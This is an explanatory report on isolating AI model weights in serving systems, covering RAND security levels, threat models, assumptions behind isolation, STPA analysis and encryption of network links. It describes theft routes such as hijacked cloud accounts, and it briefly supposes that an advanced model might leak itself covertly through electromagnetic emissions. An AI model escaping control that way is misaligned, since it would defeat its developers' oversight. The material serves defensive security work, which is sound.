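# Isolating AI model weights and serving systems: the security assumptions and how they are verified

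## What is being isolated, and from whom?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many layers, and turns the result back into text. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, which at one or two bytes each take up a few hundred gigabytes to several terabytes. Some developers publish their weights, which leaves nothing to guard, while others keep them secret and sell access to the model. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer's serving infrastructure (the machines, software and networks that run the model) sends back answers. Isolation means restricting every path by which the weights could leave those machines or an outsider's commands could reach them.

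### What a thief gains

A single file of weights holds most of what a developer has paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023. A thief avoids those costs and the cost of the research and data collection behind the model, but must still pay for the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), but may be able to infer it from the weights. A stolen research technique is useful only to a thief with the computers, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights give what *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls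 "immediate, deployable capability".

A developer whose weights are stolen loses control over how the model is used, as well as money. A developer that serves its own model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a copy on someone else's computers. Whoever holds the weights can also remove the safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights. The developer cannot recall a leaked file. RAND counted one known case by early 2024, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

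The size of the weights helps the defender. One terabyte holds as much data as more than 150 million thousand-word replies, at about six kilobytes each, and a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than the theft of a few lines of code. This is one reason RAND considers weights easier to protect than a developer's other secrets.

### Why serving gets in the way

A developer that only had to store its weights could lock them away offline, but serving a model requires a network connection and decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that methods for computing on encrypted data are still far too slow for models of this size. While the model is being served, its weights therefore stay decrypted in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, on machines that continually take input from people the developer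 doesn't know.

RAND's most demanding set of measures calls for keeping weights on a completely isolated network, except when they are used in production to serve the model. RAND wrote in its summary that protecting a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers was not feasible in 2024, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force, describes a network with no external connections, on which a developer can build, train and internally use its models. A public service cannot run on such a network. In a talk the year before, one of Thiergart's open questions was whether serving could continue at all under that degree of protection.

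### One request, there and back

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request's route, as described here, follows Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), which sets out a design the company was still researching at the time.

The user's encrypted request goes to an API server, the front end of the service. This server decrypts the prompt, converts it into tokens, and runs most of the logic around a request, but it never holds the weights. It encrypts the prompt again and sends it to an inference server, which has the weights in memory. A small program on the inference server, the loader, decrypts the prompt and passes it to the accelerators, which generate the reply token by token. The loader then encrypts the reply, and the API server returns it to the user. Engineers call this route the data path.

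The weights arrive earlier and by a different route. They are stored as an encrypted file. When an inference server starts up, it must get the decryption key from a key server, which first requires attestation, a signed report from the machine's hardware stating which software the machine has loaded. If the report matches what the developer expects, the key server releases the key and the loader decrypts the weights, which are never supposed to leave it. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, part of a reference design by the largest maker of accelerators, lists much the same components under other names: a store for encrypted models, a verifier that examines the attestation, a key broker, and a narrow endpoint through which approved callers reach the model.

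The control plane, the systems that configure and command the servers, sits behind both routes. It includes the developer's cloud accounts, the schedulers that assign work to machines, the key stores, and the remote management chips inside the servers. An operator can use a cloud provider's administration interfaces to shut down a service, duplicate it, or rewrite its security policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example in which an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service and finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, along with the entry for the key that protects them. The attacker can then decrypt the weights after one edit to the key's access policy, without sending a prompt or touching an inference server.

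### Who can reach the weights

The first group to isolate the weights from is the developer's own staff. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some held that the weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Staff may also keep copies outside the serving infrastructure, and guarding the inference server does little to secure the weights if they do. Thiergart said in 2025 that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops.

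The weights may also need to be isolated from the cloud provider that rents the developer its machines. The provider runs the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the documentation for the AI company's encrypted service, an infrastructure provider can ordinarily read anything in a host's memory. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private model serving, likewise warns that a cloud host can inspect a virtual machine's memory or analyse its network traffic. Both are concerned with users' prompts, but weights that pass through the same memory are just as exposed. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this exposure by using hardware that keeps data out of reach of the machine's operator during processing.

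It does so by relying on the hardware vendor instead. The companies that design the processors and write their firmware (the low-level software built into a device) can undo any protection that depends on those chips. Cohere concedes that some of this firmware is closed source, so outsiders can confirm its version but not inspect it.

Users have the least access, but they are by far the most numerous, and any of them may be an attacker. A malicious prompt might exploit a bug to run code on the server. A patient customer might also collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, a technique known as distillation. Isolation can help against the first attack but does very little against the second, because the service sells those answers.

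### RAND's vocabulary

Most discussion of these attackers borrows its terms from the 2024 RAND report. Its authors interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. The vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
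- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted employees

The experts then judged how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"). In one example from RAND's press release, an amateur has a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in a model's machine learning software, while the most capable states have a better than 80 percent chance.

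Each class of attacker has a corresponding security level, which is the protection a system needs to stop that class. The figures for people, time and money come from the class definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Upper size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
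| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades |

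A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system thwarts most of them. For each level, RAND also listed benchmark measures that should roughly achieve it, as guidance rather than a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some maintained that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are therefore much more reliable as descriptions of attackers than as predictions that a given set of measures will stop them. Developers do not publish a full account of where they stand on the scale, though Thiergart's informal estimate in 2025 put most of them between SL2 and SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since renamed the levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them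 from a parallel scale for research secrets, but the older names remain in wide use.

### Controls, claims, assumptions and evidence

A level describes how strong an attacker is, but a threat model must also specify which attacks a defence should stop and which it leaves out. Cohere publishes one for its encrypted service, which protects prompts and replies but carries no guarantee for weights. The threat model covers a malicious hypervisor, a privileged insider at the cloud provider or at Cohere itself, and an attacker on the network. The residual risks Cohere lists are side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from timing or similar traces), attacks that need deep physical access to the hardware, and observation of traffic patterns.

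The same page lists the service's trusted computing base. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms in a computer system that enforce a security policy. For weights, it makes sense to count people too, since a careless administrator can break the protection as thoroughly as a faulty chip. "Trusted" here means that the protection depends on a component, whether or not that component is trustworthy. Cohere's list includes the processors, their firmware, Intel's attestation service and the process that builds the software. Cohere leaves itself and the cloud provider off the list because the design is meant to stay secure even if they misbehave.

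Engineers in safety-critical industries have a format for arguments of this sort, the assurance case. The definition of NIST's *assurance case* entry joins a top-level claim to systematic argument, underlying evidence and explicit assumptions. Public statements about weight security often run these together, so the terms need separating:

- A control is a measure that someone has taken.
- A claim states what the control achieves.
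- An assumption is a condition that the claim needs and that the control does not itself secure.
- Evidence is a reason to believe the assumption.

OMG, a software standards body, defines an assumption in its model of assurance cases as a claim that someone deliberately declares without any supporting evidence or argument. An assumption that gains evidence therefore becomes an ordinary supported claim. This change is desirable because SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a widely used guide to writing assurance arguments, requires every chain of claims to rest ultimately on evidence.

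Anthropic's design illustrates all four. The control is the key server, which gives the decryption key only to a loader that has proved which software it is running. The claim is that the decrypted weights stay confidential whatever the rest of the inference server does. This depends on the assumption that the cloud provider keeps both its hypervisor and its buildings secure. Anthropic said it would rely on its compute providers for both, because the hardware features that would have removed the need were not yet well established with accelerators in mid-2025. An intruder who controlled the hypervisor might read the weights from the loader's memory even if the key server had worked correctly.

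Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite as evidence a third party's verification of Amazon's Nitro System, a server platform designed to keep out Amazon's own operators. For a developer that rents these servers, the verification supports part of the assumption, but it covers only staff access at one provider. Protection against flaws in the hypervisor's code or break-ins at the data centre would need different evidence.

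Confusing the terms can make weights seem safer than they are. "The weights are encrypted" describes a control, but most people will hear it as a claim that nobody can steal them. In the case of the hijacked administrator account, the weights were stolen even though the encryption was in place throughout. An audit can mislead in the same way. Confirming that the key server checks every attestation shows that the control works, but provides no information about the hypervisor.

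## What has to be true for the isolation to hold?

Real serving systems have so many parts that their assumptions won't all fit on a page, so an invented system is easier to reason about. Suppose a company serves one model, with a terabyte of weights, from a single cluster (a group of linked inference servers). All traffic between the cluster and the internet passes through one gateway. The gateway lets out only replies and caps them at a total of 100 kilobytes per second, enough for about 17 thousand-word replies a second. The company rents everything through one cloud account, which also holds the encrypted weights, the policy for releasing their key, and the gateway's settings. Two administrators run the account, and both must approve any change.

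The company might argue for its isolation like this:

1. Readable weights exist only in the memory of the cluster's servers.
2. The key server gives the key only to servers running approved software, and that software sends out nothing but replies.
3. Data can leave the cluster only through the gateway.
4. At the gateway's cap, a terabyte would take ten million seconds, or about 116 days, to leave.
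5. Nobody can change the software, the key policy or the gateway's settings unless both administrators agree.
6. Therefore no outsider can copy the weights within three months.

The conclusion holds only for a limited time, because the cap slows a thief down but doesn't stop them. A thief who first compressed the weights to half their size would need only 58 days, so the arithmetic in the fourth line depends on what counts as a usable copy.

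### Where the assumptions come from

For the gateway to be the only way out, the company must know every path data could take. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* names three kinds of route for stolen weights: the main network, the separate network that technicians use to manage the machines, and covert channels. In the invented cluster, each server has a remote management chip with its own network port. If a technician has connected those ports to an office network for convenience, the weights can leave without passing through the gateway. Some routes don't appear on any wiring diagram. Thiergart and colleagues want shielded racks partly because an advanced model might communicate covertly by modulating its hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

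The same premise depends on trusted links. A cable between two servers is supposed to carry data only between them, and an eavesdropper who taps it creates a new way for data to leave.

The two-administrator rule needs a protected control plane because the cloud account enforces the rule. An intruder with deep enough control of the account can switch it off and act without any administrator's approval. The rule also fails if the administrators work together. NIST's guidance on dual authorisation, which Thiergart and colleagues reprint, suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder, but a company with only two administrators has nobody to rotate in. Background checks can help, but Thiergart and colleagues call private-sector vetting inherently limited and leave open whether a developer could vet its staff well enough for SL5 without government help.

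The premise about approved software depends on three more assumptions. The first is that no machine inside the cluster is compromised. A program can be on the key server's approved list and still contain a bug that gives an attacker control. The second is that the hardware and firmware are genuine. Even an honest supplier's shipment may be tampered with in transit, and a fake chip could produce a false attestation report. According to Thiergart and colleagues, an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism. The third is that the company's suppliers are honest, since a dishonest supplier can deliver an authentic part with a deliberate flaw in it. IAPS points out that the parts to consider also include cables, cooling and power equipment.

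Finally, the cap works only if permitted outputs are small compared with the weights. In 2024, RAND made the size of frontier models an explicit technical assumption and expected them to grow substantially. Thiergart and colleagues set the same condition for their bandwidth limit and call for alternative controls where it isn't met. The condition depends on traffic as much as on the model. If the invented service became popular and sent a thousand replies per second, the gateway would have to let through six megabytes per second, and a terabyte could leave in under two days.

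### The eight assumptions side by side

A control can sometimes remove an assumption, but it usually replaces a broad assumption with a narrower one. For example, encrypting a link means trusting the keys and the encryption devices instead of the cable.

| Assumption | What fails if it is false | Can a control replace it? | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every path out is known | Weights leave by a route that nobody guards | No; shielding and unplugging close only the routes someone has thought of | A full inventory of ports and cables; attempts to smuggle data out by people who did not build the network |
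| Links are trusted | An eavesdropper reads the traffic or extends the link to an outsider | Largely; encryption moves the trust to keys and encryptors | Cable inspections; tests of the encryptors |
| The control plane is protected | An intruder rewrites the key policy or lifts the cap | In part; a limit built into hardware ignores the cloud account's commands | Takeover attempts by hired testers; a complete record of changes |
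| No machine inside is compromised | Approved software hands the weights to an attacker | In part; a cap limits how fast the weights can leave | Code review; penetration tests; logs that the servers cannot alter |
| Hardware and firmware are genuine | A backdoor defeats encryption and attestation together | In part; parts from a second maker help if an attacker must defeat both | X-ray and electrical tests; shipping records |
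| Insiders do not collude | Two approvals amount to one decision | In part; more approvers mean more people to recruit | Vetting; monitoring of staff with access |
| Suppliers are honest | A deliberate flaw arrives in an authentic part or update | In part; a second supplier helps if the flaw must be in both products | Supplier audits; independent review of source code and designs |
| Permitted outputs are small compared with the weights | The cap lets a full copy out quickly | No; the cap depends on it, though the company can shrink its outputs | Traffic measurements, repeated as use grows |

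*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a more radical trade-off, using a tamper-resistant device called a secure weight module. The module would store the weights and do all the computing on them behind a minimal interface fixed in hardware. Because it would contain no general-purpose software, it would avoid most of the bugs that could compromise a server, but the company would depend much more heavily on the module's maker and on the module being genuine.

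Some of the evidence in the table is much weaker than it looks. Thiergart and colleagues require developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests check that memory isolation keeps the host machine out, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A chip could pass all three and still contain a backdoor that a secret signal activates. A certificate is also weak evidence if the audit behind it was designed around ordinary criminals. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats the sites behind frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure, whose attackers include capable states and sophisticated insiders. Such an audit gives little reason to believe that an assumption holds against them.

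Hardware vendors publish such assumptions, usually as exclusions. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers an infrastructure administrator who tries to read memory and a thief who takes unencrypted weights from a disk. It excludes, among other things, vulnerable inference code, a compromised key-release administrator, side channels and physical attack. A buyer who relies on the product takes on each exclusion as an assumption.

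The list of eight assumptions may be incomplete. For example, the invented company also assumes that its encryption is mathematically sound, which is not listed. Omitting an assumption does more damage than listing a doubtful one because nobody looks for evidence about an assumption that isn't on the list.

### How the odds combine

Suppose the company is 95 percent sure of each of the eight assumptions, and that the assumptions are independent. The probability that all of them hold is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 0.66, so there is roughly a one in three chance that the argument rests on at least one false assumption. To be 95 percent sure that all eight hold, the company would have to be about 99.4 percent sure of each one.

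This figure describes the argument, and the weights may be safer than it suggests. Even if an assumption is false, an attacker may never discover that, or may run into another barrier. But the company loses its reason for believing its claim.

However the assumptions are connected, the probability that all eight hold is between 0.60, which is 1 minus eight times 0.05, and 0.95, the probability of any single one. Shared causes of failure raise this probability, which reaches 0.95 if the same events would falsify all eight together.

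When a thief must defeat several barriers in turn, shared causes of failure make it more likely that all of them fail. Suppose the gateway and the key policy each fail 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of the time. In the hypothetical deployment, however, one cloud account holds the settings for both. If every gateway failure came from a hijacked administrator account that also controlled the key policy, the key policy would fail whenever the gateway did, and both would fail together 10 percent of the time.

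Most real cases lie in between. Suppose an intruder takes over the account 5 percent of the time and disables both barriers, and the barriers otherwise fail independently. If each barrier still fails 10 percent of the time overall, tests of either one alone would show nothing unusual. But both fail together about 5.3 percent of the time, more than five times the 1 percent expected if all their failures were independent.

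When a single cause defeats several barriers at once, engineers call it a common-mode failure. The usual remedy is to use barriers that differ from each other. For a network link between two sites, Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one maker's firmware or key handling does not compromise both. The devices can still share other weaknesses. If the same person configures both from the same laptop, a compromised laptop can defeat both. The NIST guidance behind the requirement also warns that diversity adds complexity, which can lead to configuration mistakes.

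All of these numbers assume that failures happen by chance, but an attacker looks for the weakest assumption and targets it. The numbers also depend on who the attacker is. RAND gave an amateur and a leading state very different odds for the same attack, so "95 percent sure" means little unless the company says which attacker it has in mind. The arithmetic is most useful for comparing designs. For example, it shows that moving the key policy to a separate account with separate administrators may do more good than adding a third barrier within the existing account.

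### Assuming the conclusion

Several of the eight assumptions amount to the hope that nobody has broken in, but replacing them with a single assumption of "no successful compromise" would make the argument circular. Stealing the weights is itself a successful compromise, so this assumption already implies that the weights are safe, with or without the gateway, the cap and the two administrators. A reader can detect the circularity by removing every control from the argument and finding that the conclusion still follows.

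The assumption that no inference server is compromised is not circular, because an attacker could still take the weights through the cloud account, so the company needs controls there. The assumption is still a strong one, because inference servers process text from untrusted users all day.

The evidence for an assumption can also be circular. Suppose the company believes its servers are clean because their logs show no intrusion. If an intruder on those servers could edit the logs, the logs are good evidence only if the servers are already clean. Sending the logs immediately to a separate machine, where the servers cannot alter them, removes the circularity, at least for events before the intruder gained full control.

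In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide to a method of hazard analysis, John Thomas warns safety engineers against a similar mistake. They shouldn't list "aircraft experiences unsafe flight" as a hazard, because "unsafe" is the word the analysis is meant to define. He recommends naming the actual condition, such as two aircraft coming closer than the permitted distance. The invented company should likewise replace "the system is compromised" with a specific condition, such as "the cluster is sending weight data to a machine outside it".

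Designs that presume a breach avoid circular reasoning by including the break-in in the security claim. The company claims that even if an attacker controls a server, no more than 100 kilobytes per second can leave the cluster, rather than assuming that no server is compromised. Thiergart and colleagues justify their bandwidth limit this way, as a hard cap that holds "even if attempts go undetected". The handbook's standard form for such requirements is that if the hazard occurs, a stated action must prevent or reduce the loss.

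Some part of the system has to be presumed safe, because no design can protect the weights from an attacker who controls every part of it. The cap must therefore be enforced outside the parts the attacker is presumed to control. The invented company's cap would still hold if an intruder took over a server, but not if they took over the cloud account, where they could raise the limit by changing a setting. This is why Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce their cap.

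### From assumptions to requirements

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in the handbook, is one way for engineers to work out what to build from a list of assumptions. It treats safety as a control problem. Engineers decide which states the system must never enter, then ask how its human or automatic controllers could let it enter them. Parts that each work as designed can still combine to cause a loss, so the analysis does not start from broken components. The handbook presents STPA as suitable for security as well as safety, and Carnegie Mellon University (2026) has presented a security variant, STPA-Sec, for systems that contain AI.

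The method has four steps, illustrated here with the invented deployment. In the first, the people responsible for the system name the losses they cannot accept. Here there might be two: an outsider obtains a usable copy of the weights, or customers lose the service. They then derive hazards from these losses. A hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances, such as the cluster releasing weight data outside its boundary. They restate this hazard as a constraint that the cluster must not release weight data outside its boundary. If it does so anyway, a second constraint requires someone to detect the flow and stop it before a usable copy has left.

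In the second step, the engineers draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The administrators control the cloud account, which configures the key server and the gateway, and the key server controls which machines receive the key. Attestation reports and logs travel in the other direction.

In the third step, the engineers ask how each command could cause a hazard. A controller may give a command it should withhold, fail to give one that is needed, give one at the wrong time, or keep one in force too long. For example, the key server might release the key to a machine running unapproved software, or an administrator might raise the cap for a repair and leave it raised over the weekend.

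The fourth step is to explain why this would happen. The key server might release the key wrongly because an intruder had added a program to the approved list, or because a counterfeit chip had signed a false report. These are failures of two of the assumptions, that the control plane is protected and that the hardware is genuine, but they are specific enough to act on. The first explanation could become a requirement that the key server reject any change to the approved list unless it carries two signatures, made with keys that the cloud account does not hold. The forgotten cap could become a requirement that every temporary increase expire automatically after an hour. A tester can check either requirement in an afternoon, but not an assumption as broad as "the control plane is protected".

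In March 2026 Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young presented an exercise that applied the method to an AI data centre facing a nation-state attacker. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) describe a tactical analysis as one that starts from threats, adds technical controls and uses them to assess an existing design. A strategic analysis instead starts from goals and losses and guides the design choices. Their team mapped the steps of the data centre's work onto a generic architecture, cut every unnecessary step and feature, defined how each controller must behave, and then repeated the cycle in more detail.

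The cutting is what most distinguishes the exercise from a list of controls. It produced five design decisions:

- The service can be intermittent and tolerate delay.
- The software is fixed, and there is no networking.
- The equipment is custom-built for its one purpose.
- Only restricted physical inputs enter the site.
- As few people as possible work there.

Several of these reduce or remove an assumption that an added control would only protect. A site without networking has no outside link to trust and no remote administrator for an intruder to impersonate. Fixed software gives a supplier fewer chances to send a malicious update, and a smaller staff means fewer people who could conspire. Comer and Young conclude that the ordinary approach, a general-purpose system with controls added, "has limited upside".

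The first decision in the 2026 exercise gave up near-constant online availability, which a commercial service needs. A public chatbot company could use STPA to sharpen its requirements, but it could not remove its network. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes the same trade-off, with strictly partitioned facilities, data diodes (devices that let data travel in one direction only) and mathematical proofs for critical components. RAND considers these facilities buildable with proven technology, but recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access rule out many other uses.

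Such a company can instead use a catalogue of measures. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against 31 attack vectors and is meant to be adopted step by step within six to twelve months. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from July, also works from threats and gaps. A catalogue suits a system that is already running, and it saves each developer from rediscovering common attacks. It is less helpful with a condition that many controls depend on, such as the integrity of the one account that configures them. The two approaches can be combined, since the handbook allows engineers to apply STPA to a finished design to look for gaps.

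The evidence for STPA in this setting is still limited. Comer and Young say it took two days instead of two months, and quote an unnamed executive who found it better than other methods at getting "from security goals and assumptions to concrete plans". These are impressions from one exercise, and no second team tried another method for comparison. The presenters also report that accurate refinement was possible only with subject experts in the room, and that departing as far as they did from the standard procedure required a facilitator.

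Outsiders also have trouble drawing the control structure, because they need to know who can command what. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three systems-safety methods to a related case, an AI coding agent working inside a frontier developer. The operational data needed for a definitive assessment is not public, so the study records where each method lacks the information to proceed and which disclosures would let the analysis continue.

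## How far can the network links be trusted?

Two of the eight assumptions are that the network links are trusted and that the company knows every path out. Trusting a link means that nobody outside can read what it carries (secrecy), that nobody can alter the data or insert commands without detection (integrity), and that the link leads only to the machines it is supposed to reach. Encryption can provide secrecy, and authentication codes sent with the encrypted data can provide integrity. Neither can rule out an extra path, because an encrypted connection can carry stolen weights as well as replies.

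The risk differs between network links. Weights should never cross the public gateway, but they cross the connections inside a data centre every time a server loads a model.

### From the public gateway to the servers

Engineers usually protect the link between the gateway and the servers with TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, or with IPsec, which does a similar job for all traffic between two machines. Both stop an eavesdropper from reading prompts and reveal any change made in transit, but the eavesdropper can still see when messages are sent and how long they are.

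Encryption does much less to protect the weights. A malicious prompt can arrive properly encrypted from a paying customer. If it gives the attacker control of a server, the attacker can send weight data back over the same approved connection, and encryption then hides the theft from any monitor that lacks the key. The developer therefore has to inspect replies where they are readable. The NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reprint suggests enforcing strict message formats and watching for unusual traffic volumes.

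A data diode restricts the direction of traffic but not its content. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. Data cannot flow backwards whatever the software does, because the receiving end has no light source. This also means the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived. Ordinary internet connections rely on such acknowledgements, so engineers have to use a different protocol that repeats data or adds enough redundancy to repair errors.

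A chatbot needs traffic in both directions, which takes two diodes. Nothing can leave through the inbound diode, so defenders can concentrate on the outbound one. But an intruder could disguise weight data as replies, and the outbound diode would let the data through. Diodes work best for traffic that only needs to flow one way. If a server sends its logs out through a diode, for example, someone who breaks into the logging machine cannot use that link to send commands back.

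Diodes are central to RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centres, which aims at SL5. The design divides the facility into strict partitions so that an intruder in one does not automatically control the rest. Engineers formally verify the protocols for crossing between partitions, meaning they prove mathematical statements about those protocols. For example, they might prove that no sequence of messages from the request-handling partition can make the partition holding the weights release them.

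A test checks only some of the possible messages, while a proof covers all of them. But the proof applies to a mathematical description of the protocol, which the finished equipment may not match. RAND's method makes a mismatch less likely by working from concept down to circuit and keeping features to a minimum.

Fixed software and limited connectivity make the design unsuitable for a public chatbot. Even for the specialised uses it intends, RAND calls for detailed design and prototyping next, so the strategy has yet to be proven in a working facility.

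### Between servers

The largest models do not fit in one accelerator's memory, so developers spread them over many. Accelerators in the same server or rack exchange data over a fast dedicated connection, which NVIDIA calls NVLink. Racks communicate over networks such as Ethernet or InfiniBand. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), which proposes a defence for serving systems, notes that these networks carry pieces of the model as well as intermediate results. An eavesdropper between two racks might therefore collect weights.

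Encryption of this traffic varies by product. NVIDIA supports encrypted NVLink connections among up to eight accelerators in its HGX B200 and B300 servers. For the older H100 and H200 systems, it offers Protected PCIe, a mode that puts eight accelerators and their four switches under the protection of one virtual machine but leaves NVLink unencrypted to gain speed. An answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack could expose the unencrypted data, but adds that an attacker may have trouble finding equipment to decode NVLink because the technology is proprietary. That difficulty might stop a criminal gang, but it is a weak reason to trust the link against a state that can build its own equipment.

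According to Jain and colleagues, NVIDIA's confidential computing can protect a domain no larger than a single rack and does not encrypt traffic between racks. A developer with several racks has to encrypt those connections separately. A single machine that doesn't support confidential computing is enough to break the guarantee for the whole cluster.

Many clusters also use remote direct memory access (RDMA), a fast networking method that lets one machine read another's memory without involving the second machine's processor. If engineers divide the network wrongly, another customer's machine on the same cluster may be able to reach memory that holds weights. Encrypting the link would not help, because the request would look legitimate.

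Encryption also doesn't help if the machine at the other end is an impostor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists, among the company's recent changes, a requirement that internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. Such checks generally depend on each service holding a secret key, so they stop an outsider who plugs in a new machine but not an intruder who has stolen a key from an existing one.

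### Between the processor and the accelerator

When a server starts, the weights travel from the main processor's memory to the accelerators over PCIe, an internal connection. The same three conditions apply to this connection, although engineers rarely think of it as a network link. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, in which a passive listener on the connection reconstructed a neural network without loss.

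NVIDIA describes two ways to protect the connection between the processor and the accelerator. With bounce buffers, the processor encrypts the data and puts it in a staging area outside its protected memory. The accelerator then collects the data and decrypts it. With inline encryption, hardware at each end encrypts everything sent over the connection, so the data needs no staging area. Both methods hide the contents, but an observer may still learn something from the timing of transfers.

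Jain and colleagues cite studies in which confidential computing added roughly 10 to 20 percent to response times, and say that most inference runs without it. NVIDIA reports up to 98 percent of normal performance on newer chips, a best case from its own benchmarks. Confidential computing protects the weights better in transit than in the accelerator's main memory, where the hardware controls who may read them but they are not encrypted.

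CloakLM is meant to protect against an attacker who gains access to that memory or the connection leading to it. Jain and colleagues say they trust the host's operating system, hypervisor, drivers and serving software, but not the physical connections, the neighbouring machines or anyone who can touch the hardware. Confidential computing takes nearly the opposite approach, since it treats the hypervisor as untrusted and relies on the chip.

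CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order, scatters the weights across the accelerator's memory in small pages, and fills idle capacity on the PCIe connection with meaningless traffic. The serving software keeps the map that locates each page, so a thief who copies the raw memory gets every byte of the model but not the map.

The team tested the method on three openly available models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt an 11-gigabyte portion of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. In an emulated wiretap on a small image classifier, scrambling the order of the layers cut the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. The meaningless traffic by itself is a much weaker barrier. It lengthened the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds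 to a little over eight minutes, which is still very fast for stealing a model.

Most of the delay occurs at start-up. The extra traffic added about 9 seconds to loading for the smallest model and 36 for the largest, or a little over a second per billion weights. Shuffling the pages took about another 1.5 seconds per accelerator. Once the service was running, the team measured no slowdown when they reshuffled only once every 1,500 steps. More frequent shuffling protects better against someone who watches continuously, but it slows the service.

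Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". Anyone who controls the host can read the map and undo the scrambling. The memory test also used a fairly simple attack, which tried page orders until the model produced a known correct answer. A better attack might look for statistical similarities between pages that belong together, which the team did not test. The results are good evidence of protection against published attacks, but much weaker evidence of protection against a state that has time to invent a new one.

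### Between sites

A developer with several data centres needs network links that run outside its own buildings. Version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard, released in March 2026, states its uncertainty more openly about these links than about any other problem.

The task force behind the standard is a non-profit founded in March 2025, and its technical members include security engineers from frontier developers. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put the protection in place within six months of deciding to do so. The first version therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised hardware. Thiergart and colleagues wrote this version as a set of additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, so a developer that already follows the catalogue can see what is new.

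The network has two layers. The outer layer, the air-gapped SL5 Network, has no outside connections but can span several data centres and offices if every site meets the standard's physical requirements. It contains the weight enclaves, which hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them for training, inference, fine-tuning or research into the model's workings. Enclaves run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Researchers run most experiments in the outer layer, where they can try new code more freely.

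Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and no network link may directly connect two enclaves. A cap on outbound data keeps the weights from leaving over the network, so a developer that wants a model at a second site has to carry it there on encrypted drives.

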